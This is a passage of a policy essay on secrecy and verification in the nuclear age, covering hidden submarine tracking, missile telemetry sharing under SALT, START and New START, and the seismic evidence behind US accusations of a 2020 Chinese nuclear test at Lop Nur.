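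In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, and lied about how it had happened. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by releasing intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The release is not in doubt, but Green and Long partly inferred the reasons for it. They point out that the ability to overhear low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

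The United States apparently tried to get the benefits of both secrecy and disclosure with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar. It let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while misleading them about how. French intelligence had obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. The United States allegedly used it to work out what false information the Soviets would believe. A CIA official who helped design the deception has said, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon released misleading information about stealth aircraft.

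In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This is consistent with a successful deception, but stealth may also just have been hard to counter. Green and Long claim only that the partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks this kind of compromise should be routine. A navy can show that it can hit ships at long range without revealing its missile's technical details. He also points out that secrecy can make a weapon less effective, because crews who never practise with it under realistic conditions may not be able to use it properly. The weapon's owner may then overestimate its own strength.

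Disclosure can also help a technology spread. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) debates this risk. A rival that copies a capability can use it against the original owner, which may be worse than a countermeasure. In the example above, where revealing gains 3 and loses 2, an expected loss of more than 1 from copying would make secrecy the better choice. The risk may be limited, because knowing about a technology is often not enough to reproduce it. The Soviets had good reason to want quieter submarines in the 1960s but did not match American ones until the 1980s. The risk is greater for a technique that a rival can copy without rebuilding its shipyards.

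### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

Green and Long's argument is about long peacetime competitions. In a crisis, a wartime advantage is more valuable because war is more likely. If the chance of war in the example rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected loss from revealing the weapon rises from 2 to 10. But the possible gain also rises, because revealing the weapon might prevent the war.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen and colleagues (2024) use a formal model to ask when this gain is worth having. In the model, an aggressor and a defender are each unsure of the other's strength and resolve, and revealing a secret weapon can make sense in three situations.

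| Purpose of revealing | When it makes sense | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| To substitute for direct military pressure | One side is much stronger, but the other does not realise it | The weaker side notices the weapon and revises its estimate |
| To reduce risk | The two sides are about equal, and the aggressor is gambling to avoid a loss | The aggressor's leaders see that they have underestimated the danger |
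| To compensate for weakness | Poor performance in another war has made a state look weak | The rival gives the new weapon more weight than the recent failures |

Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons for the third reason, because its poor performance in Ukraine has lowered Western estimates of its strength. They also warn that a badly handled disclosure could cause escalation or give the rival time to find a countermeasure.

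The case for reducing risk is the hardest to accept because it assumes that leaders who are taking reckless gambles will respond sensibly to new information about their chances. The effect of announcing a weapon also depends heavily on what the weapon does. Announcing one that would help defend an island may persuade an aggressor to wait, but announcing one that could destroy the aggressor's missile submarines could persuade its leaders that waiting is dangerous.

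Mahnken (2020) suggests in *Selective Disclosure* that the United States could strengthen deterrence by hinting at capabilities that may not exist. This might work, but a rival that expects such tricks has less reason to believe a genuine disclosure in a crisis.

### A threat that the rival does not know about

Hidden tracking at first changes only one side's calculations in a crisis. In the earlier example based on Schelling's work, a state loses 60 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first, so it strikes if it thinks the probability of being attacked is above 0.6. Suppose secret tracking lets its owner destroy most of the rival's missile submarines, reducing the owner's loss from striking first to 40. The owner's threshold then falls to 0.4, while the rival's stays at 0.6 because it still thinks its submarines are safe.

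If the rival discovers the tracking, it may put its loss from being struck first at 150, since it would have little left to retaliate or bargain with. Its threshold then falls to 0.4 as well. It will probably also think an attack is more likely, because it has learned that its opponent has been preparing for one.

A lot therefore depends on when the rival finds out. The Soviets learned of their weakness in peacetime and had years to move their submarines and make them quieter, but a government that found out during a crisis would have much less time. CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming* recounts a similar worry among critics of the Navy's 1986 strategy, who feared that attacks on the bastions would lead Soviet leaders to use their missiles rather than lose them.

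Arms control offers little help while the capability is secret. The United States could not have offered to limit its tracking of Soviet submarines without disclosing that the tracking worked. Even then, the Soviets would have struggled to verify compliance, since a submarine that is good at following others goes unnoticed. The conflict between transparency and security would have arisen as soon as anybody proposed a deal, earlier than in Iraq, where it arose when inspectors asked for access.

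Mahnken suggests that the United States might benefit if its competitors worried about their nuclear deterrents, because they would then spend money on protecting them instead of on conventional forces. That could eventually make their deterrents safer, but the competitors would be afraid for years before the protection was in place.

### Could missile submarines become easy to find again?

Many analysts worry that new sensors and AI will make the oceans "transparent". In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Tye Graham and Peter Singer describe a five-layer network, from the seabed to space, that China is building across the western Pacific. CSIS argues in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* that new mobile sensors are already making submarines "increasingly vulnerable to detection".

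Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, disagrees. He examines whether the main technologies in this debate, including quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI, would improve detection. He finds that only AI would, by processing the sounds that passive sonar picks up. Sanchez considers this an evolutionary improvement and thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades.

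Better processing would continue the U.S. Navy's work with SOSUS in the 1960s and 1970s, when better computers helped it pick out faint tones from background noise. It makes more use of the sound that reaches a sensor, but little sound from a quiet submarine does.

In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sanchez explained that missile submarines have been so hard to attack because they give off weak signals and can threaten their targets from anywhere in a very large area. A disarming strike would therefore need a massive, coordinated search. By a rough calculation, covering 3 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 9,500 sensors if each could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away. Even with double that range, it would take about 2,400.

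An attacker would also have to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, its chance of finding all ten would be only about 35 per cent, and a single surviving submarine could still do terrible damage.

Stefanick (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. A navy can use the new technologies to protect its own submarines as well as to hunt its rival's, and he expects protection to improve faster. He thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

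The Cold War record gives some reason for caution about these forecasts. Long and Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States had tracked submarines and mobile missiles far more successfully than most analysts believed, during and after the Cold War. Outside analysts can judge what physics allows, but they cannot easily know what a navy has secretly achieved. Still, the Soviet submarines of the 1960s were loud and had to pass through known barriers to reach their targets. A modern navy with quiet submarines and long-range missiles has neither weakness, so Sanchez's conclusion seems more likely to be right than the predictions of transparent oceans.

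## Missile treaties: satellites, test signals and inspectors

Missile submarines depend on staying hidden, but missile silos are large and fixed in place. By the early 1970s, American and Soviet satellites could photograph and count silos. The photographs could not show how much weight each missile could carry or how many warheads it had. U.S.–Soviet missile treaties began with what satellites could count and gradually extended to missiles' carrying capacity and warhead numbers.

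### SALT I and the counting of launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. One restricted missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles and let either side add submarine launch tubes only if it retired older launchers.

Launchers were convenient to limit. A State Department history, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, records that "intensive research" had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Coe and Vaynman note that talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and they think SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved since then.

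Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. Blinding a reconnaissance satellite would have broken this rule. Each side also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, which presumably included putting a roof over a new silo to hide it. The agreement did not list the forbidden activities, but both governments relied on satellites, and either could expect the same treatment if it interfered with the other's.

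The freeze allowed both sides to put more warheads on each missile, which they were already doing. Launchers can be counted in satellite photographs, but a silo looks the same whether its missile carries one warhead or ten.

### What a test flight gives away

A rival can learn much more when a missile flies. During a test flight, instruments on the missile radio their readings to the ground. A rival with satellites or listening posts in the right places can also record these readings, called telemetry.

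The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* lists some of what telemetry reveals: the missile's launch weight, how long its fuel burns, how many times it manoeuvres to release a warhead, and its throw-weight. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of everything the missile sends towards its targets after its main engines have burned out, including the warheads, any decoys and the dispenser that releases them.

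An analyst can estimate throw-weight from the missile's acceleration. A stage gets lighter as it burns fuel, so if its thrust is constant, and the analyst corrects for gravity and air resistance, the missile accelerates faster in proportion. The mass left at the end of the last stage's burn is

m = F ÷ (a₁/a₀ − 1)

where F is the mass of fuel burned, a₀ is the acceleration at the start and a₁ is the acceleration at the end. To take invented numbers, suppose acceleration rises from 20 to 80 metres per second squared while the stage burns 6 tonnes of fuel. The missile must then have a quarter of its earlier mass, so 2 tonnes are left. If the empty stage accounts for half a tonne, the throw-weight is 1.5 tonnes.

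Telemetry also helps with counting warheads. After the last stage burns out, the dispenser typically releases one warhead, adjusts its course and releases the next. The adjustments show up in the data even if the dispenser makes them without releasing a warhead. The largest number of releases in any test is a reasonable guide to how many warheads the missile can carry, because a military would be reluctant to rely on an arrangement it had never tested.

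### SALT II and encryption

SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited the number of launchers and some characteristics of the missiles. Each side could test only one new type of land-based long-range missile. An existing missile counted as new if certain features, including its launch weight and throw-weight, changed by more than 5 per cent. Where similar weapons came under different limits, such as bombers with and without long-range cruise missiles, the treaty required differences that the other side's satellites could see. It could not require such visible differences for throw-weight.

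SALT II banned each side from deliberately withholding telemetry from its missile tests when this would impede verification. But as the Congressional Research Service explains, the treaty did not specify which data were needed for verification. Each side therefore decided what it could encrypt in its own tests.

The United States had a reason not to tell the Soviet Union exactly which signals it needed. Doing so would have revealed something about which signals it could intercept and interpret. Interception was a clandestine capability, and the Soviets could have weakened it, for instance by transmitting at lower power.

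The Soviet Union went on encrypting much of its telemetry. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration accused it of violating SALT II by encrypting so much and by testing the SS-25, a mobile missile. The Soviet government described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, but the administration said the two missiles' throw-weights differed by more than 5 per cent, which would have made the SS-25 a forbidden second new type. The Soviet government disagreed, and encryption made the dispute harder to settle. The U.S. Senate never approved the treaty, although both sides broadly observed its limits until 1986.

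### Two rounds of talks on inspectors

Mobile missiles were hard even to count. In the early 1980s the two governments began negotiating over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), land-based missiles that could reach targets across Europe but not across the Atlantic. Many were small enough to move at night without satellites detecting them, so verifying a limit on them would require inspectors.

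In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Reagan's officials wanted a stricter standard than the 1970s one, which had required the United States to detect only militarily significant violations in time to respond. But Coe and Vaynman show that both sides came to fear such wide access. Soviet officials thought inspectors would study missiles the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American factories and might have learned about stealth technology and radar. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

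In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States reduced what inspectors would see. It proposed to monitor only one missile production plant on each side. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, also made missiles that the treaty would allow, so the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Inspectors would also visit declared sites that had housed the banned missiles. The negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

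Soviet leaders had also come to doubt their military's objections to inspections. According to memoirs and Politburo records cited by Coe and Vaynman, the leaders concluded that the generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power.

Coe and Vaynman treat the resulting INF Treaty of 1987 as a success for their theory of the transparency–security trade-off. The treaty is fairly good evidence for the theory, because arguments over inspection delayed it even after the two sides had settled the limits. But apart from the redesign, the Soviet Union was also becoming more willing to admit inspectors in general. In 1986 it accepted on-site inspections of military activities in a separate agreement on Europe. Perkovich adds in *No Losers* that the United States proposed eliminating these missiles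 in 1981 partly to win support in Congress for new weapons, and that Mikhail Gorbachev's acceptance came as a surprise. Gorbachev probably made a deal possible, and the narrower inspections made it safe enough for both sides.

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later broke the treaty with its 9M729 cruise missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, describes Russia's record as "decades of Russian deceit" and American credulity. The 9M729 supports the charge of deceit, but it is little evidence of whether inspectors were useful, because the United States discovered the missile through its own intelligence after the inspectors had left.

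### START I: open broadcasts and exchanged recordings

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited the total throw-weight of each side's long-range missiles. It also assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and neither side could test or deploy a missile with more. Both rules depended on information from test flights, and this time the negotiators specified what each side had to provide.

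Article X, printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, required a side testing a missile to broadcast all the missile's on-board measurements. The article banned encryption and jamming. It also banned narrow radio beams, which a rival might not be able to pick up, and capsules that stored the data for recovery after the flight. After each test, the testing side had to hand over recordings of everything the missile had broadcast.

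Recordings are not much use unless the other side knows how to read them. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002), which includes later amendments, the testing side had 65 days to deliver the recordings and explain their format. It had to identify which readings gave the missile's acceleration, stage separation times and warhead release times. It also had to supply a record of the acceleration, with at least five readings a second and a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared.

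In the earlier example, an error of 0.1 at each end of the burn would change the estimated throw-weight by only about 1 per cent, while a 5 per cent error in the fuel estimate would change it by almost 7 per cent.

Each side could also check for doctored recordings by comparing the recordings it received with the signals it had intercepted, though those signals might have gaps. *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990), by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, recommended that the Soviets keep their transmission power and signal characteristics unchanged so that the satellites could continue to collect telemetry, with recordings as a supplement.

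START I allowed the side testing a missile to keep a good deal private. The testing side chose what to measure. It had to give the position of every reading in the data, but it could identify most readings by a label instead of a name, according to the official American commentary, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. A rival could therefore learn how much a missile carried without being told how its guidance worked. The testing side also did not have to explain the format of data broadcast by the reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads down through the atmosphere.

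The ban on concealment also had exceptions. Each side could encrypt data or store it on board in up to 11 tests a year, but the exceptions never covered the missile's stages or its dispenser. Onboard storage was mostly for the part of reentry when hot, electrically charged gas around the vehicle blocks radio signals. The U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* shows that neither government could publish the other's data without its agreement.

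Inspectors checked what telemetry and satellites missed. START I provided for 12 types of inspection, including ten visits a year to check that individual missiles carried no more warheads than the treaty allowed. For mobile missiles, inspectors watched the gates of assembly plants and used serial numbers to follow each missile through its life. The Congressional Research Service judges that a determined government could still have hidden some missiles, but only at a higher risk of detection.

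### New START's smaller exchange

By 2010 Russia no longer wanted to share as much telemetry. It was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so Russia would have revealed far more under the same rules. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. As a compromise on telemetry, the two sides agreed to exchange it for an equal number of launches, up to five a year.

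The detailed rules, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, were much looser than START I's. In a further agreement, the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012) settled which part of the flight the data would cover.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | Nearly all | An equal number for each side, at most five a year |
| Encryption | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned only for launches that a side might offer for exchange |
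| Part of the flight | The whole flight, including the release of warheads | From first-stage ignition to the command that separates the dispenser |
| Record of acceleration | Required | Not required |
| Data from reentry vehicles | Recordings, but no key to their format | Excluded |

The exchanged data therefore stopped just before the manoeuvres that would have shown how many warheads a missile could release. This did not undermine verification, because New START did not limit throw-weight or use tests to decide how many warheads to count. Each side declared how many warheads its missiles actually carried, and inspectors checked a sample. Robert Gates, the U.S. defense secretary, said the United States did not need telemetry to verify the treaty. The exchange was meant to provide some openness about the two forces.

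In practice the exchange was smaller still. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reports an agreement that each side would share data on just one of its 2012 launches. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, complained about a similar arrangement for the previous year and predicted that Russia would offer data on ageing missiles and encrypt tests of new ones. The rules allowed this. It was a real loss for American intelligence but would not have helped Russia exceed the limits on deployed warheads.

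New START also dropped the permanent monitors at missile plants. American officials accepted this partly because Russia was adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and because they had 15 years of START I records to build on.

### After the treaties

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. It said it would keep to the limits but stopped providing the data that would have helped confirm this. The United States responded by withholding much of its own data, including telemetry.

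New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up. The concern about China would remain even if the war ended, since China was never a party to these treaties and Washington now wants enough weapons to deter both Russia and China.

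Each side can still learn a lot about the other's forces on its own. It can use satellites to count silos, watch submarines in port and photograph bombers on their airfields. Its radars and infrared sensors can follow test flights, and its listening posts can record any telemetry the other side leaves unencrypted. Press reports during the New START negotiations suggested that newer, mostly classified technology could replace the exchanged telemetry, but outsiders cannot check this.

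The number of warheads on each missile is much harder to see. A country with 400 missiles that carry one warhead each but have room for three could add 800 warheads without building any launchers. A rival might notice unusual activity at the bases, but it can no longer send inspectors to look under a missile's nose cone. New START's bans on concealment and on interference with satellites have also ended. The detailed knowledge the United States gained under START I is still useful for the missiles Russia had then, but will become less so as Russia replaces them.

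### Why rivals could share performance data

Telemetry was easier to share than the secrets of Saddam's palaces or the U.S. Navy's sonar because it did much less to help a rival attack. A rival that knows a missile can carry 1.5 tonnes still doesn't know where the missile is or how to shoot it down. The negotiators could also separate this information from more sensitive data. Data on a missile's stages and dispenser showed what the treaty limited, so START I required the testing side to disclose it, but allowed that side to keep much more of the data on its reentry vehicles secret.

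SALT II restricted throw-weight but let the side testing a missile judge which readings its rival needed. START I avoided this problem by naming the readings to be shared, so that the data matched the limits. The Congressional Research Service thinks the exchange of data may also have discouraged each side from assuming the worst about the other's missiles. That is plausible but hard to prove, because relations were improving anyway.

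The arrangement did not last, even though it specified the right data. Russia accepted nearly complete openness when both sides had missiles to test, but resisted it once most of the new missiles were its own. The system also relied on long-range missile tests being hard to hide. A government could encrypt the signals, but its rival would usually know that a flight had taken place and could ask about it.

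## Underground nuclear tests: judging explosions from seismic signals

A government may be able to hide a nuclear explosion deep in rock, though it can hardly hide the flight of a long-range missile. Often the only sign to reach other countries is a tremor, which their seismometers record along with thousands of earthquakes and mine blasts. A rival has to judge from the tremor whether a bomb caused it and how powerful the bomb was. This is now easy for large tests but harder for small ones. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a 2020 test that, if it happened, was small enough to be mistaken for a minor earthquake.

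### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock in every direction. This mostly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves that shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists therefore compare the strength of the two kinds of wave. They also estimate where the tremor began, because one that started 30 kilometres down was too deep to be a bomb in a drilled hole.

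The explosive power of a bomb, called its yield, is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. Seismologists estimate it from the tremor's magnitude, on a scale where each whole step means ten times as much ground motion. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. One kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45, and 150 kilotons gives about 6.1. The formula assumes a "coupled" explosion, in which rock tightly surrounds the device and takes the full force of the blast. The figure of 4.45 also depends on the local geology, since some rock carries seismic waves much better than other rock.

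### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s seismologists often could not tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so a ban on all nuclear tests seemed to require inspectors who could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to agreeing on the number of visits. Early in 1963 Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the treaty's wording. Inspections could reassure a government that its rival was not testing in secret, but inspectors could also use the visits to spy.

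Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. No technical expert had derived either one. The numbers meant little without knowing how many tremors were unexplained. Suppose there were 50 in a year and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 6 per cent chance of going to the right place, and seven would give them 14 per cent. If better seismology cut the list to ten, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent, so three visits with the short list would be more than twice as likely to include the right site as seven with the long one.

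The talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty the two governments signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where inspectors were needed. The naval powers had taken the same approach between the wars, when they limited the ships they could watch from outside. Both sides went on testing underground.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union returned to the issue of underground tests in 1974 with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Nobody could mistake an explosion of that size for an earthquake. But each government now needed to measure the yield of the other's tests, and the measurement depended on geology that it could not inspect.

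The main American test site was in Nevada, where the rock deep underground absorbs more of a seismic wave than the rock beneath the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan. A Soviet bomb therefore produced a larger magnitude than an American bomb of equal yield. If the difference was 0.4 magnitude units, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have estimated its yield at more than 500 kilotons. American specialists knew they had to correct for this but disagreed about how much.

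The Reagan administration said that some Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. In a 2011 article collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Krepon recalls that the treaty was "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating" in the Senate. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German foreign policy institute, estimates that each side conducted about 300 more underground tests before the treaty came into force.

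The United States and the Soviet Union tried a more direct measurement in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada that August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan in September. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the explosion's yield from how fast the cable shortened. Distant rock had no effect on the result. Seismologists could then compare this yield with the magnitude they had recorded far away.

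The single measured explosion gave seismologists a known yield for correcting their formula, though it could not prove the yields of all earlier Soviet tests. It also showed that each side could let the other's scientists work next to a live nuclear test. A new protocol gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's larger tests. For calibration, it also required the two governments to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of some explosions. The treaty came into force in December 1990.

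The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. Either side could still ask for consultations about these breaches.

### A network for a complete ban

Scientists began preparing to monitor a complete test ban long before governments were ready to negotiate one. The Group of Scientific Experts, which met at the disarmament talks in Geneva from 1976, brought together seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. They worked out how stations around the world could share data in a common form and ran large trials of the system. Daley notes that this work took two decades and produced ideas that negotiators later put into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. He takes it as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political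 agreement, and people now cite it as a precedent for monitoring AI.

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. By February 2026, the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, had certified 307 of the 337 facilities planned for monitoring it (CTBTO, 2026). These include seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for very low-pitched sound in the air, and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Radioactive traces matter most in a dispute because they can show that an explosion was nuclear.

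Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains how seismic monitoring works. Stations continuously send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there compares the ground's motion over a short period with its average over a longer one and flags sudden increases. Many stations are arrays of instruments, and combining their recordings makes signals easier to distinguish from noise. In theory, an array of 16 can detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single instrument could detect. The data centre then looks for flagged signals that could have come from the same place at the same time, and analysts review the results.

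The CTBTO says the network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. By the formula above, a 500-ton explosion in hard rock would have a magnitude of about 4.2. This is consistent with Kitov's estimate that the reviewed bulletin for the region around China's Lop Nur test site is complete only above about magnitude 4.0. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

Governments have the final say on what a signal was. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) points out that under the treaty they could also demand explanations from each other and request an on-site inspection. But neither option is available until the treaty comes into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

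### Hiding a test in a cavity

A state can make a test look smaller by firing the device inside a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In a coupled test, the blast crushes and melts the surrounding rock. In a cavity, the hot gas expands before it presses on the walls, so much less of its energy goes into the rock. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested this method successfully with nuclear explosions during the Cold War.

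How well a cavity muffles an underground explosion depends on the rock and the cavity's shape. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the U.S. National Academies of Sciences, in which the largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made the explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. In harder rock, the academies expected a factor of 20 to 40. Kitov cites trials with chemical explosives in long, tunnel-like cavities, which reduced the signal by a factor of only about 5 to 10.

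The cavity is hard to dig secretly and to seal. According to Kitov, a one-kiloton test would need a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres, or a volume of roughly 33,500 cubic metres. If the volume needed grows in proportion to yield, a 380-ton test would need about 13,000 cubic metres. The tester would have to dig this out without attracting attention and then stop radioactive gas from leaking through cracks. Salt deposits under thick, impermeable layers are best for containing the gas.

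### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the U.S. under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. He said it had carried out one on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide its activities, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The United States had voiced suspicions before. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) quotes a 2020 report in which the State Department complained that China often blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory.

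The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". China called the charge completely groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, about 450 miles away, and that there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The CTBTO now said that at 9:18 GMT its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, which were far too weak for it to judge the cause with confidence.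 This is compatible with its first statement, because the network can detect a tremor without being able to identify it, but Osugi reasonably wonders why that statement did not mention the events.

The signal was faint, at magnitude 2.75. Ten known Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an American earthquake and tsunami education group. Ground motion at magnitude 2.75 is about 140 times weaker than at 4.9.

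NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion. But a natural earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), said the signal could have come from a few tons of chemical explosive and that nothing published so far tied it to the test site.

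SWP argues that the pair of signals strengthens the case. The roof of a cavity may collapse a few seconds after a device explodes in it, causing a second tremor, and SWP says this is "precisely what happened". The published locations do not support such confidence. A collapse would occur at the site of the explosion, but the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart. Osugi notes that both are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. The coordinates may be badly wrong, since NORSAR said it could not determine the location precisely, but in that case they are poor evidence for a collapse as well.

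Satellite images did little to settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They add that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in a tunnel without leaving a visible trace.

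Kitov has made the most thorough published search of the seismic records. He used the waveforms of 76 past events in the region as templates to search for weaker signals of the same shape, a method that can find events about ten times smaller than the standard method can. For 21–23 June he found 30 possible events that were either missing from the official bulletin or closely matched events in it, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining or other industrial activity. He did not identify a nuclear test, and analysts have not yet reviewed the events individually.

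His results also show why greater sensitivity leads to more false alarms. Thirty events in three days is a rate of about 3,650 a year. If a method for recognising explosions wrongly picked out only 1 per cent of them, it would produce more than 30 false alarms a year in this region alone, not counting mine blasts, which are real explosions. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test.

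### How big could it have been?

If the tremor was an explosion, the formula gives a yield of about 5 tons for a coupled device, because (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 is −2.27 and 10 to that power is 0.0054 kilotons. Multiplying by 70, the salt-dome factor, gives about 380 tons. The table shows how the estimate changes with the type of cavity and with a magnitude error of 0.3, which would not be surprising for a weak signal at one station.

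| Magnitude | Coupled | Tunnel (factor 5–10) | Cavity in hard rock (factor 20–40) | Cavity in salt (factor 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 2 tons | 11–22 tons | 43–86 tons | 150 tons |
| 2.75 | 5 tons | 27–54 tons | 110–220 tons | 380 tons |
| 3.05 | 14 tons | 68–136 tons | 270–540 tons | 950 tons |

The salt column may not apply. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suitable for decoupling because Lop Nur is a salt lake, but Liang says that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. For a cavity in such rock, 110 to 220 tons is a better central estimate than 380.

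Even the coupled figure is uncertain, because seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions. If the signals of small explosions grew in direct proportion to yield, the 0.75 would become 1 and the coupled estimate would rise from 5 tons to 20. Published estimates vary about as much. Osugi reports a NORSAR range of 3 to 15 tons, while Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the yield was perhaps tens of tons. The State Department's estimate is 10 tons, according to SWP.

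SWP assumes that China decoupled the explosion, so it multiplies those 10 tons by 20 to 40. It concludes that the resulting yield of 200 to 400 tons "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. This argument is close to circular, because there would be little reason to assume decoupling unless one already suspected a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the yield is 10 tons, which is well within the range of chemical explosives.

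The size affects what China could have learned. According to the National Academies report, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. The estimates in the table fall on both sides of 100 tons. China has carried out only 45 acknowledged tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it probably has more to gain from each new one.

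### What else could settle it

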